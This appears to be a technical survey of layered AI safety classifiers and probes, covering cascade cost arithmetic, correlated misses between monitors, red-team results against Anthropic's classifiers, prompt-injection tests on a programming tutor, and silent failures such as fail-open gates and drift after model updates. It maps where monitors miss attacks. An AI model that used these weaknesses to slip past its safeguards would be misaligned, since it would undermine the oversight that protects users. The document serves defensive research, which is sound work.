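Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed account of how such a system evolved. The system began without a cascade. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers. They started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content, such as methods for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model generated training examples from this list, so the team could cover a new danger by editing the list and generating more examples. The answer classifier gives a score at every token, as Qwen3Guard-Stream does.

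The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a public service.

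A revised version used smaller classifiers, new thresholds and a longer list of harmless content. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the attack success rate fell from 86% to under 5%. The people who spent 3,000 hours attacking the prototype did not test this version.

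Sharma and colleagues also used a sample of prompts from the human tests to measure what each classifier contributed. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time with Claude's safety training alone, 2% with the prompt classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. These prompts were weak attacks. Even a model without safety training gave harmful answers to only 16% of them, probably because many testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers.

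The tests also exposed a software error. For a time, the engine didn't stop immediately when the answer classifier flagged a text, so testers could receive up to 128 more tokens.

### Reading the whole exchange

In further tests for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that some attacks got past both classifiers because neither checked the answer together with its prompt. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the base model writes it, keeping the prompt in the classifier's KV cache. They used their existing prompt classifier for this without special training.

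The exchange classifier took 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model, based on Claude Haiku 3.5, replaced the small one that had checked the answers. But testers found serious failures less than half as often. The team counted a failure as serious if one attack obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

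To reduce the cost, they built a cascade from two new exchange classifiers. The costly one was based on the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, and the cheap one cost about a third as much. About 10% of traffic was escalated to the costly classifier. With c₂ set to 1, the formula gives:

C = 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433

The cheap classifier accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of the spending, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

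The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Most of that saving came from the newer compute-heavy classifier, which would have cut compute by a factor of three even if it had processed all traffic by itself. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts 2.3, and rounding in the published figures could explain much of the difference.

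The lightweight classifier accounted for 77% of the compute, so halving the escalation rate to 5% would cut the total by only 12%, while halving the classifier's own compute would cut it by 38%. The team therefore looked for a filter that used almost no compute.

### Training a probe for streamed text

They chose a linear probe, which reuses the base model's activations. They estimate that even a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard with 4 billion parameters. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already found that using a probe as the low-compute filter in a cascade could cut the computation more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy, though they tested it only on prompts and on attacks aimed at other classifiers.

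Like the ADTGuard filter, the probe must score every token of a streamed answer, although each training exchange has only one label. Suppose the message to the witness opens with "I am writing about the trial on 3 May", words a court office could also use to open a letter about travel expenses. If half of the training exchanges with this opening are harmful, an ordinary loss is lowest when the probe gives the opening a 50% chance of harm. That is a fair forecast for the exchange as a whole, but the opening itself is harmless, and a filter with a threshold of 0.4 would cut off the court's letter after one sentence. Wei and colleagues adjusted the labels for ADTGuard, while Cunningham and colleagues kept the labels and changed the loss.

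They first smoothed the scores. During training, the probe's score at each token is the average of its logits over the last 16 tokens:

s = (z₁ + z₂ + ... + z₁₆)/16

If 15 tokens in a 16-token window have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8, the average is −3.25, which corresponds to a 4% chance of harm. Without smoothing, the single high token would have given almost 100%. If all 16 tokens have a logit of 3, the chance of harm is 95%. Smoothing therefore prevents an isolated spike from producing a high score, but a harmful passage still produces one. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results.

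When the probe is in use, the engine replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit with the previous average:

new average = α × new logit + (1 − α) × old average

This requires the engine to store only one number between tokens, where the 16-token average would require it to keep the recent logits.

The other change was to weight the loss towards the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. For an exchange with smoothed scores s, the weight of token t is:

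weight(t) = e^s(t) / Σ e^s

The loss is the sum of the usual error at each token, with each error multiplied by this weight. If an exchange has smoothed scores of −3, −2 and 3 at three points, the weights are 0.002, 0.007 and 0.991, so almost all the loss comes from the last point. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.07, compared with 1.74 if all three points counted equally. Scoring the harmless opening as harmless adds very little to the loss, because the probe gives the later, harmful part a high score.

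If the exchange is harmless, the score of 3 is a false alarm, and the loss is 3.02, compared with 1.07 under equal weights. A heavy penalty makes sense because a single alarm stops the rest of a streamed answer.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attacks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. It did best when it used every layer of the base model and both changes to the training. With all three filters set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of public chatbot conversations, the probe beat the classifier from the earlier cascade that used less compute and almost matched the one that used more. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is one reason to use it to escalate exchanges and to base refusals on a combined score.

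### The final rule

In the 2026 production system, the probe scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose the system blocks any message with a final score above zero. If the landlord letter gets 1 from the probe and −5 from the classifier, its final score is 0.55 − 2.25 = −1.7, and it goes through. If the witness message gets 3 and −1, its final score is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2, and the system blocks it. In a plain cascade, the witness message would go through because only the classifier's score of −1 would count. Combining the scores works better than either filter alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

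The probe escalated about 5.5% of production traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, that is 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges were allowed. If the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives C = 0.055, which is 7.9 times lower than the earlier cascade's 0.433. Cunningham and colleagues report about an eightfold reduction.

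The table compares the four systems. The computation column covers the safeguards alone and is scaled so that the original pair equals 100.

| System | Computation | Serious failures in human tests | Failures per thousand queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
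| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The drop in added computation is the best-supported result. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the revised 2025 system.

Measured like for like, refusals fell by 32%, from 0.073% of traffic to 0.05%. The 0.073% is the rate for the two-classifier design, which Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt for the newer comparison. Anthropic's summary describes the drop as 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% was the rise in refusals caused by a chemical-weapons filter in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The final system refuses more than either of the two systems before it.

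The failure rates are based on very few cases. If the final system were no better than the original pair, testers would find about 3.7 serious failures on average in 198,000 queries. They would still find one or none about 12% of the time, assuming failures are independent. If it were only as good as the cascade before it, they would find one or none almost half the time. The results therefore can't show that adding the probe made the system harder to defeat, but they suggest that it didn't make the system much worse, which is useful given the eightfold saving.

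Other conditions also changed between the tests. The first system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the middle two protected Opus 4, and the last protected Sonnet 4.5. For the last two systems, the team changed the rewards, replaced half of the eight questions and gave testers sample questions with marking guides. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the base model matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection. The changes to the tests could have made failures easier to find, in which case the table understates the progress.

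In 1,700 hours of testing, no tester got the final system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers had also failed to get fully detailed answers to all the questions from the earlier cascade, but experts outside the bounty programme later succeeded. The testers' failure with the final system is therefore weak evidence that it has no general weakness.

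The team chose the mixing weights for the filter combinations on the same data they used to report the offline results, which favours the combinations. The effect is probably small for the probe and classifier, since equal weights did almost as well as the best ones. In the same tests, that combination matched the classifier alone with a hundredth of the compute. But with 5.5% of production traffic escalated, the formula gives only about an 18-fold reduction in compute compared with running the classifier on everything.

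All the human tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. These topics are rare in ordinary conversations, which helps keep escalation low. A filter for threats or harassment would receive far more borderline text, such as stern letters to landlords, and might need to escalate much more than 5.5%.

### Other rules for escalation

In OpenAI's filter for biological risks, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a fast classifier decides whether content is related to biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute checks the content that is. Recognising biology is easier than recognising a dangerous request, so a small model should be able to do it reliably. But the filter has to escalate all biology content, including homework on cell division, so p can't fall below biology's share of the traffic, and the cascade would save almost no compute on a service used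 mainly by biologists.

Google DeepMind uses two thresholds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Prompts that score below the lower threshold go through, those above the upper one are blocked, and only those in between go to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a decision. Harmful prompts are rare, so blocking the high scores directly saves little computation. The main advantage is probably that the probe can block a prompt that the language model would wrongly clear. The disadvantage is that a harmless prompt with a very high score is refused without a second check.

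The lowest error came from sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A cheaper setting, which by the formula escalates about 2% of prompts, still had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of its cost. Kramár and colleagues used a weighted error that counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a miss. Most of the differences between cascades are within the margin of error, and the team chose the best settings on the test data. They tested only prompts, so their results don't cover streamed answers.

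Their tests on long prompts show how much the averaging method matters. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in prompts containing large amounts of computer code, because fifty tokens with a score of 5 hardly change the average of a million tokens with a score of −3. A probe that took the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, giving more weight to the important ones, missed only 3%. It was trained only on short prompts, and training on long ones took 22 times as much compute. If a cascade used a probe that averaged over the whole prompt as its low-compute filter, an operator who tested it only on short prompts could overlook almost complete failure on long ones.

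### Spending a fixed budget

If an operator can escalate only 10% of exchanges, the obvious ones to choose are those with probe scores near the middle, where the probe is least certain. McKenzie and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2025 that collects a batch of texts and sends a fixed number of the most uncertain ones to a stronger model.

A small guard's uncertainty is an imperfect guide to when to call a larger one, because the larger one may do no better on the same texts. *SafeRoute* (2025) tries to predict which texts a large guard will get right and a small one wrong, and calls the large guard only for those. On a public test set, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 0.67 with 1 billion parameters and 0.71 with 8 billion. An ideal router, which called the large guard exactly when it would correct the small one, scored well above both and used the large guard for only a small share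 of the texts.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, put a number on the benefit of escalation. They define the value of sending a text to the stronger model as:

value = P(correct label, stronger model) − P(correct label, probe)

If the probe gives the witness request a 30% chance of being harmful and the stronger model gives it 90%, the value of escalating it is 0.6. If another harmful request gets 50% from the probe and 45% from the stronger model, the value is −0.05. The probe is less certain about this second request, but escalating it would waste computation and make the score slightly worse. Calculating the value requires the correct label, which isn't available for a new text, so Pona and colleagues trained a second probe to predict the value from the base model's activations. The system escalates a text when the prediction exceeds a threshold.

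They tested this on detecting high-stakes conversations, a broader category than harmful ones that includes many medical questions. With up to 35% of texts escalated to a 27-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than with the batch method. When the model receiving the escalated texts was weaker than the probe on average, the advantage was 6.6 points. In that case the system escalated only about 35% of texts even when allowed 80%, because further calls did not help, while the batch method always escalated as many as it was allowed.

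The threshold can also come with a statistical guarantee. The operator chooses a limit, such as escalating at most 30% of texts, and the method tests possible thresholds on labelled examples until it finds one that meets the limit with 90% confidence. The escalation rate exceeded the limit in only 3 to 4% of 500 random trials.

Guaranteeing accuracy means escalating more texts. Pona and colleagues set a minimum accuracy of 80%, and their method returned a threshold that fell short in 5.6% of trials. Choosing a threshold that appeared to meet that minimum on the same examples fell short in 43.6%. But the guaranteed thresholds escalated 45% of texts on average instead of 21%, and in about a third of trials the method found no threshold it could guarantee.

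These budgets are much larger than the 5.5% in Anthropic's system, partly because about half of the test examples were high-stakes. The guarantees also hold only if future texts come from the same population as the labelled examples. An operator can collect new examples as ordinary traffic changes, but someone trying to defeat the filter will look for texts unlike any of the examples collected.

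## How reliable is a stack of imperfect filters?

When three filters each miss 10% of harmful requests and any one of them can block a request, the share that gets through depends on how much their misses overlap. If the misses are independent, 0.1% of harmful requests get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If all three filters miss the same requests, 10% get through, and two of the filters add delay and computation without catching anything new.

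False refusals accumulate too. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, independently of the others, a stack of three refuses 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97% of them. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, then out of a million requests the stack blocks nearly all of the 100 harmful ones and about 29,700 harmless ones. Only about 0.3% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

Test sets hide this problem because a much larger share of their content is harmful than in ordinary traffic. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), 16.6% of the answers in the PolyGuardPrompts test set are unsafe. If a single filter missed 10% of harmful content and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless content, about 95% of its blocks would be correct on a test set with that share. On traffic with one harmful request in 10,000, only 0.9% of its blocks would be correct.

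### Any, all or a weighted score

The operator can reduce false refusals by requiring more than one filter to agree. The table shows the results of three rules for the same three filters, again assuming independent errors.

| Rule | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any filter can block | 0.1% | 2.97% | 0.3% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 0.03% | 25% |
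| All three must agree | 27.1% | 0.0001% | 99% |

If the errors overlapped completely, every row would show 10% missed, 1% refused and 0.9% correct. A plain cascade follows the "all" rule.

These rules ignore how confident each filter is. If each filter flags scores above 0.5 and the message to the witness scores 0.45 on all three, none of the rules blocks it. If the landlord letter scores 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, the "any" rule refuses it. A threshold of 0.4 on the average score correctly blocks the message, which averages 0.45, and allows the letter, which averages 0.3. A weighted score can also give the better filter more influence, as Anthropic's production system does.

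*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested two monitors on a simple grammar task, one that read a model's internal features and one that applied a hand-written rule. The internal monitor raised some false alarms and the rule raised none. Flagging only when both monitors flagged ("all") removed the false alarms without losing any detections, while flagging when either did ("any") was no better than using the internal monitor alone. The paper concludes that "any" helps when monitors miss different cases, and "all" helps when they raise false alarms on different cases.

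With many filters, independent errors would make a vote extremely reliable. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) proposes a vote among detectors at different layers of one model and limits the chance of a false alarm to:

P(false alarm) ≤ e^(−2L(q − β)²)

L is the number of detectors, β is the false alarm rate of each one, and q is the share of votes needed to block. With β = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the combined false alarm rate is at most 4% for 10 detectors and 0.17% for 20. But the proof assumes that the detectors' errors are roughly independent, which may not hold because a model computes each layer's hidden states from those of the previous layer. If the errors overlapped completely, 20 detectors would still block 10% of harmless prompts.

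A majority vote can do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) asked 15 models multiple-choice questions about law. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Safety filters do a different job, but a majority vote among them can also do worse than the best filter.

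### How often filters miss together

Most stacks fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap. If two filters have miss rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both miss the same text is:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two filters' misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses this formula to show how far a stack's filters are from being independent. For two filters that each miss 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% when ρ is 0, 4.6% when ρ is 0.4 and 10% when ρ is 1.

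*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap for gates that check an AI agent's actions before they run. The test included 560 actions that a gate should block. One gate matched the text of the action against 174 hand-written patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. The pattern gate missed 13.4% by itself and 1.3% when combined with one of those judges, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

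Yang converts these results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the extra judge is worth about a third of an independent layer. For the pattern gate and the judge, n is about 2.1.

Using judges from different companies helped little. Pairs of judges from one company were worth 1.21 to 1.32 layers, and pairs of a DeepSeek judge and one from another company were worth 1.31 to 1.43. This fits *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. Choosing a different developer may reduce the overlap, but more accurate models still tend to fail on the same cases.

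Guards built from the same model probably overlap even more. *ThinkGuard* (2025) reports that Aegis Guard, which Nvidia made by adding an adapter to Llama Guard, behaves much like Llama Guard, but it bases this on example outputs, and the size of the overlap remains unknown. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026), however, found that a shared model family did not predict which monitors an attacker would fool together, while a shared source of information predicted this much better. Two different guards that read the same message may therefore protect less than two copies of one guard with access to different evidence.

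A filter's accuracy by itself is a poor guide to its value in a stack. Yang added rules about cloud services to the pattern gate, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when requests for human review counted as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that a set of three judges had missed. By contrast, summed over the four possible sets of three judges, the original gate caught 86 cases that the judges had missed, compared with 22 for a fourth judge.

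The pattern gate's apparent independence from the other gates is unproven, because the samples were too small even on the main data. On data from another team, where every gate missed most cases, the misses of pairs that included the pattern gate fell only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The pattern gate also missed 52.9% of actions from areas its rules did not cover, and a partner with independent errors can't make up for a gate that weak.

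### Do detectors inside the model share its blind spots?

A linear probe can use only what the base model has already computed, and the model's own refusals depend on the same kind of information. If a request produces only a weak internal signal of harm, the probe may miss it and the model may answer it. These shared misses do the most damage, because the base model would have refused many of the requests the probe catches.

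Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested this with 647 harmful requests, each written in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered at least one softer version. Karne set each filter to flag 1% of ordinary chat prompts and counted how many of the 344 it missed.

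| Filter | Input | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | text | 153 |
| WildGuard | text | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | text | 245 |
| Attention probe | base model's hidden states | 259 |
| Latent Guard | base model's hidden states | 261 |
| Linear probe | base model's hidden states | 270 |
| Llama Guard 3 | text | 321 |

The three internal detectors missed about three quarters of the requests, possibly because the base model's own signal of harm was too weak. Karne measured this signal in standard deviations of its value on ordinary prompts. It was 3.8 lower for the softer versions of the 344 requests than for the blunt ones. Latent Guard flagged prompts with a signal above 2.1, but the requests that Gemma answered averaged only 1.2 to 1.5.

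But Llama Guard 3, which never reads the base model's hidden states, did worst of all. Qwen3Guard's internal signal of harm also fell when the wording was softer. When Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's hidden states toward blunter wording without changing the text, the guard flagged all of the answered indirect requests, up from 26%. Text guards can therefore have the same blind spot as the base model without sharing its representations, perhaps because their training examples state the harm plainly.

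Combining the filters helped little. Of the 21 pairs, 15 missed requests together more often than independent errors would predict. The best pair under the "any" rule cut misses from 153 to 108, but it flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts instead of 1%. gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 when its threshold was loosened to flag the same 1.8%. When pairs could flag at most 1% of ordinary prompts, none beat the best single filter under the "any" rule, because both filters in a pair needed stricter thresholds. With the same limit, averaging the two scores beat the best single filter for only one pair, which missed 133. All seven filters together missed 184.

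Other evidence is more favourable to internal detectors. Anthropic found that its probe and its text classifier tended to make different mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the difficulty of each harmful request explained most of the overlap in failures between layers around one model, and about a third around another. They had expected the layers to fail together because they depend on the same network.

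In *PGuard* (2026), the internal detectors GradSafe and SIREN scored about 0.4 out of 1 on a hard set of jailbreak prompts, while a third, NExT-Guard, scored 0.77. The text guard Qwen3Guard scored 0.86. The three internal detectors used different base models, so their scores may reflect the base model as well as the detector design. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) leaves open whether hidden states reveal any danger that the text does not. The best reason to use a probe is still that it takes little compute. An operator who wants it to catch cases that the text guard misses should measure how often both miss the same request, using requests that the base model actually answers.

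### Stacks that refuse more than their parts

The arithmetic of stacking assumes that one filter doesn't change what the next one receives. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a seven-layer stack that violated this assumption. One layer added instructions that encouraged refusal, and another made slightly altered copies of each prompt and took a majority vote among the responses. The other five layers were two probes, a guard model and two filters for unusual text.

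They ran the stack on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, with 100 harmless prompts on topics close to harmful ones. The model alone refused 8%, and with one layer added it refused between 8% and 39%. Together, the single-layer versions refused 60 different prompts, so 60% is the natural estimate for the whole stack. The stack actually refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no single-layer version had refused. It also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench.

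These figures are much worse than those of a carefully tuned system such as Anthropic's, but they show that an operator can't calculate a stack's false refusal rate from separate tests of each layer when some layers alter the prompt or the generation. Similarly, some adapters that are safe alone are unsafe in combination.

The false refusal rate also depended on the type of prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one probe's threshold to block about 1% of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of the 100 harmless prompts. Some increase was likely, because prompts close to harmful topics are harder to judge. An operator who promises a 1% false refusal rate therefore has to specify which traffic it applies to.

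### Accuracy outside the test set

Guards can also do much worse on unpublished prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared several guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy also fell the most, from 91% on the public prompts to 34% on the new ones. With only 145 new prompts, the 34% has a margin of error of about 8 points, far too small to explain the drop. The paper suggests the guard may have been fitted too closely to public tests or trained on some of the public prompts. The new prompts may also have been harder.

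Language greatly affects some guards and barely affects others. The F1 scores below come from *OpenGuardrails* (2025) and cover answers in PolyGuardPrompts. The last column averages the languages that the paper does not list separately.

| Guard | English | Arabic | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.4 | 46.8 | 52.2 |
| WildGuard | 74.5 | 44.4 | 58.8 |
| PolyGuard | 77.7 | 77.2 | 74.9 |
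| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters, strict | 78.4 | 77.2 | 77.0 |

Multilingual training seems to close most of the gap. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports an average of 83.1 over the 17 languages with only 0.8 billion parameters, and *CREST* (2025) reports that its guard did nearly as well on low-resource languages it hadn't trained on as on its training languages. But the scores depend on the test. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports that PolyGuard has an F1 score of 87.5 on English prompts from another collection, RTP-LX, but averages only 76.6 on that collection's less common languages. Also, many of the PolyGuardPrompts texts are translations from English, so they may contain little local slang and few references unfamiliar to English speakers.

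A typo can break a probe that reads the hidden state only at the affected token. *Latent Undertow* (2026) cites an estimate that over 40% of real messages to language models contain typing errors or faulty grammar. It found that a typo sharply changes the hidden state at that token, but the change fades within a few tokens, so reading the hidden state slightly later fixes the problem.

There is less evidence on long conversations and new policies. Google DeepMind tested its probes on long prompts, but a single long prompt differs from a conversation in which the user's aim emerges over 20 turns. For new policies, the best evidence is OpenAI's own test of gpt-oss-safeguard, in which even the larger model got every label right for fewer than half of the texts.

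### Layered filters for a programming tutor

*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) measured security, usability and delay together. The tutor helps students with programming exercises and should not hand over complete solutions. The defence has four layers: a list of 30 text patterns, a check on the output's structure, markers that separate the student's text from the tutor's instructions, and a monitor for repeated attempts over a session.

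The test used 369 attempts to get around the tutor's rules and 111 ordinary student questions. For comparison, Maiorano also ran Meta's small classifier Prompt Guard and the NeMo Guardrails toolkit, set up to judge each question with GPT-4.1.

| Defence | Attempts let through | Ordinary questions blocked | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0 ms |
| Text patterns alone | 69.7% | 0% | 0.03 ms |
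| All four layers | 46.3% | 0% | 2.5 ms |
| Prompt Guard | 38.5% | 3.6% | 74 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0% | 16.2% | 1,471 ms |

No defence in the table is best in every column. NeMo Guardrails stopped every attempt but blocked 18 of the 111 ordinary questions and sometimes took almost five seconds. The four-layer defence blocked no ordinary questions and added almost no delay, but let through nearly half of the attempts.

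With a more permissive configuration, however, NeMo Guardrails let through only 2.4% of attempts and blocked no ordinary questions, with about 200 ms of extra delay. On this test, an operator could therefore have both security and usability by accepting a wait of over a second and a charge for each call. With a higher threshold, Prompt Guard also blocked no ordinary questions and let through 40.7% of attempts, fewer than the four-layer defence. Maiorano compared these settings on the test questions, so the settings might do less well on new questions.

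The false refusal rate for ordinary questions is also uncertain, since zero errors in 111 questions is consistent with a true rate as high as 2.7%. The questions were synthetic, and real students may phrase things in ways that match the patterns. The four-layer defence worked much less well in Portuguese, where it let through 73.5% of attempts, compared with 25.1% in English. A third of the Portuguese attempts used wording that none of the patterns covered.

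Maiorano then sent the 171 attempts that passed the four layers to a tutor running on GPT-4.1. The provider's own filter stopped 71 of them, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. A search of the replies for typical patterns found no leaked solutions, though it could have missed subtle ones. The system as a whole did well, but the value of the four layers is unclear, because the provider's filter and the tutor might also have stopped many of the 198 attempts that the layers blocked. Karne's advice to judge a filter on the requests that the model would otherwise answer applies here too.

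### Testers who adapt

All the attempts in the tutor study were fixed in advance. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that testers who adapt to a defence have defeated layered pipelines that did well on fixed tests.

Defenders reply that a separate filter is easy to retrain when someone finds a weakness. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings and on harmless requests worded in similar ways. The guard then caught 89% of the harmful requests that the base model answers, up from 24%, and the gain carried over to other test sets. Training only on the harmful requests raised the figure to 98% but made the guard flag more harmless text. Adding harmless prompts that sound dangerous, a common remedy for false refusals, removed the gains on other test sets. The guard apparently learned to treat indirect wording as a sign that a request was harmless.

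Retraining addresses weaknesses that people have found and reported, so its value depends on how quickly they do so. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend testing the whole stack, because estimates from separate layers overstated its strength. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* argues for monitors that check independent records, so that an attacker can't deceive them with a single false text.

### When a filter is unavailable

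If a filter times out, the engine can pass the text unchecked (failing open) or stop it (failing closed). Suppose a single filter misses 10% of harmful requests, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones and times out on 1% of all requests. If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, failing open raises the expected number of misses from 10 to 10.9. Failing closed avoids that rise but refuses about 9,900 more harmless requests. Failing closed might be worth it for a filter against weapons development but would be hard to justify for one against rude language.

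In a cascade, an operator could let the first filter fail open and the second fail closed. If the first filter escalates 5.5% of traffic and the second is unavailable 1% of the time, failing closed at the second filter stops only 0.055% of traffic, all of which the first filter has already flagged.

In a stack of three independent filters under the "any" rule, losing one raises the miss rate from 0.1% to 1%. If all three run on the same server and fail open together, everything gets through unchecked. Under the "all" rule, losing a single filter also lets everything through if the engine counts a missing verdict as "safe", because blocking requires every filter to flag the content.

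### Version mismatches

A filter can also go wrong while it appears to be working. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* examined 16 updates of public language models by training a probe on the old version, setting its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and running the same probe on the new version. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the false refusal rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

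The AUC hardly changed, moving by at most 0.0058 in any comparison. To see why, suppose three harmless prompts score −3, −2 and −1, two harmful ones score 2 and 3, and the threshold is 0. If an update adds 1.5 to every score, the harmful prompts still score higher than the harmless ones, so the AUC remains 1. But the harmless prompt that scored −1 now scores 0.5, so the filter blocks it.

The repair is simple if the operator has kept some harmless prompts. With 1,000, the operator runs them through the new model and sets the threshold so that only the ten highest scores are above it. On average, this returned the false refusal rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting the threshold can't repair a probe that no longer ranks prompts correctly. The same paper cites *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), in which simulated changes to a classifier's input reduced its AUC to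 chance while its confidence stayed high.

Guards that run through an outside provider can change without the operator updating them. In Yang's tests, the provider answered 50 of 112 batches with Claude Opus 4.8 although Yang had requested Claude Opus 5. For 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was the model name recorded in the log.

Changing the version of the judge model can greatly change its error rates. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions and wrongly flagged 4 of 379 harmless ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and wrongly flagged 76. The difference can't be entirely due to the version, because an earlier run recorded as Sonnet 4.6, with different batches and instructions, missed 38 and wrongly flagged 6. An operator should therefore log which model answers each call and repeat the tests whenever the model or its instructions change.

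### A gate with nothing behind it

Flagging a text for further checking only helps if the next check runs. One of Yang's judges flagged 47 of the 560 harmful actions for human review. The share of harmful actions that get through is 1.4% if a reviewer stops all 47, but 9.8% if nobody reviews them and they go ahead. A software error that stops a low-compute filter from calling a more compute-intensive one would have the same effect, and the first filter's log would still look normal.

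An operator can look for such failures by regularly sending known harmful prompts through the live system and checking that every expected layer records a verdict. The prompts should cover each kind of harm separately. In the tests of model updates, a deliberately altered update weakened detection of one kind of harm. This did not trigger the checks on AUC or false refusals, but labelled harmful prompts of that kind revealed it.

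## Who can switch the layers off, and what does the model do without them?

A developer that keeps its safety layers separate from the base model can offer that model under several sets of rules. Anthropic has done this since June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), both names refer to the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards sent requests on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards for Mythos 5 and released it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It released the 5.1 versions in September and the 5.2 versions in November in the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions confirms that they have identical weights.

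### Who gets which version

Anyone can use Fable, but Mythos users have to pass a check first. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two programmes for this. The Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes the biology safeguards for professional research and leaves the others in place, so a vaccine researcher who joins it still can't get help writing exploits. The Cyber Verification Program does the equivalent for security teams. In September it covered only certain Opus and Sonnet models, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, teams can now apply for Mythos too.

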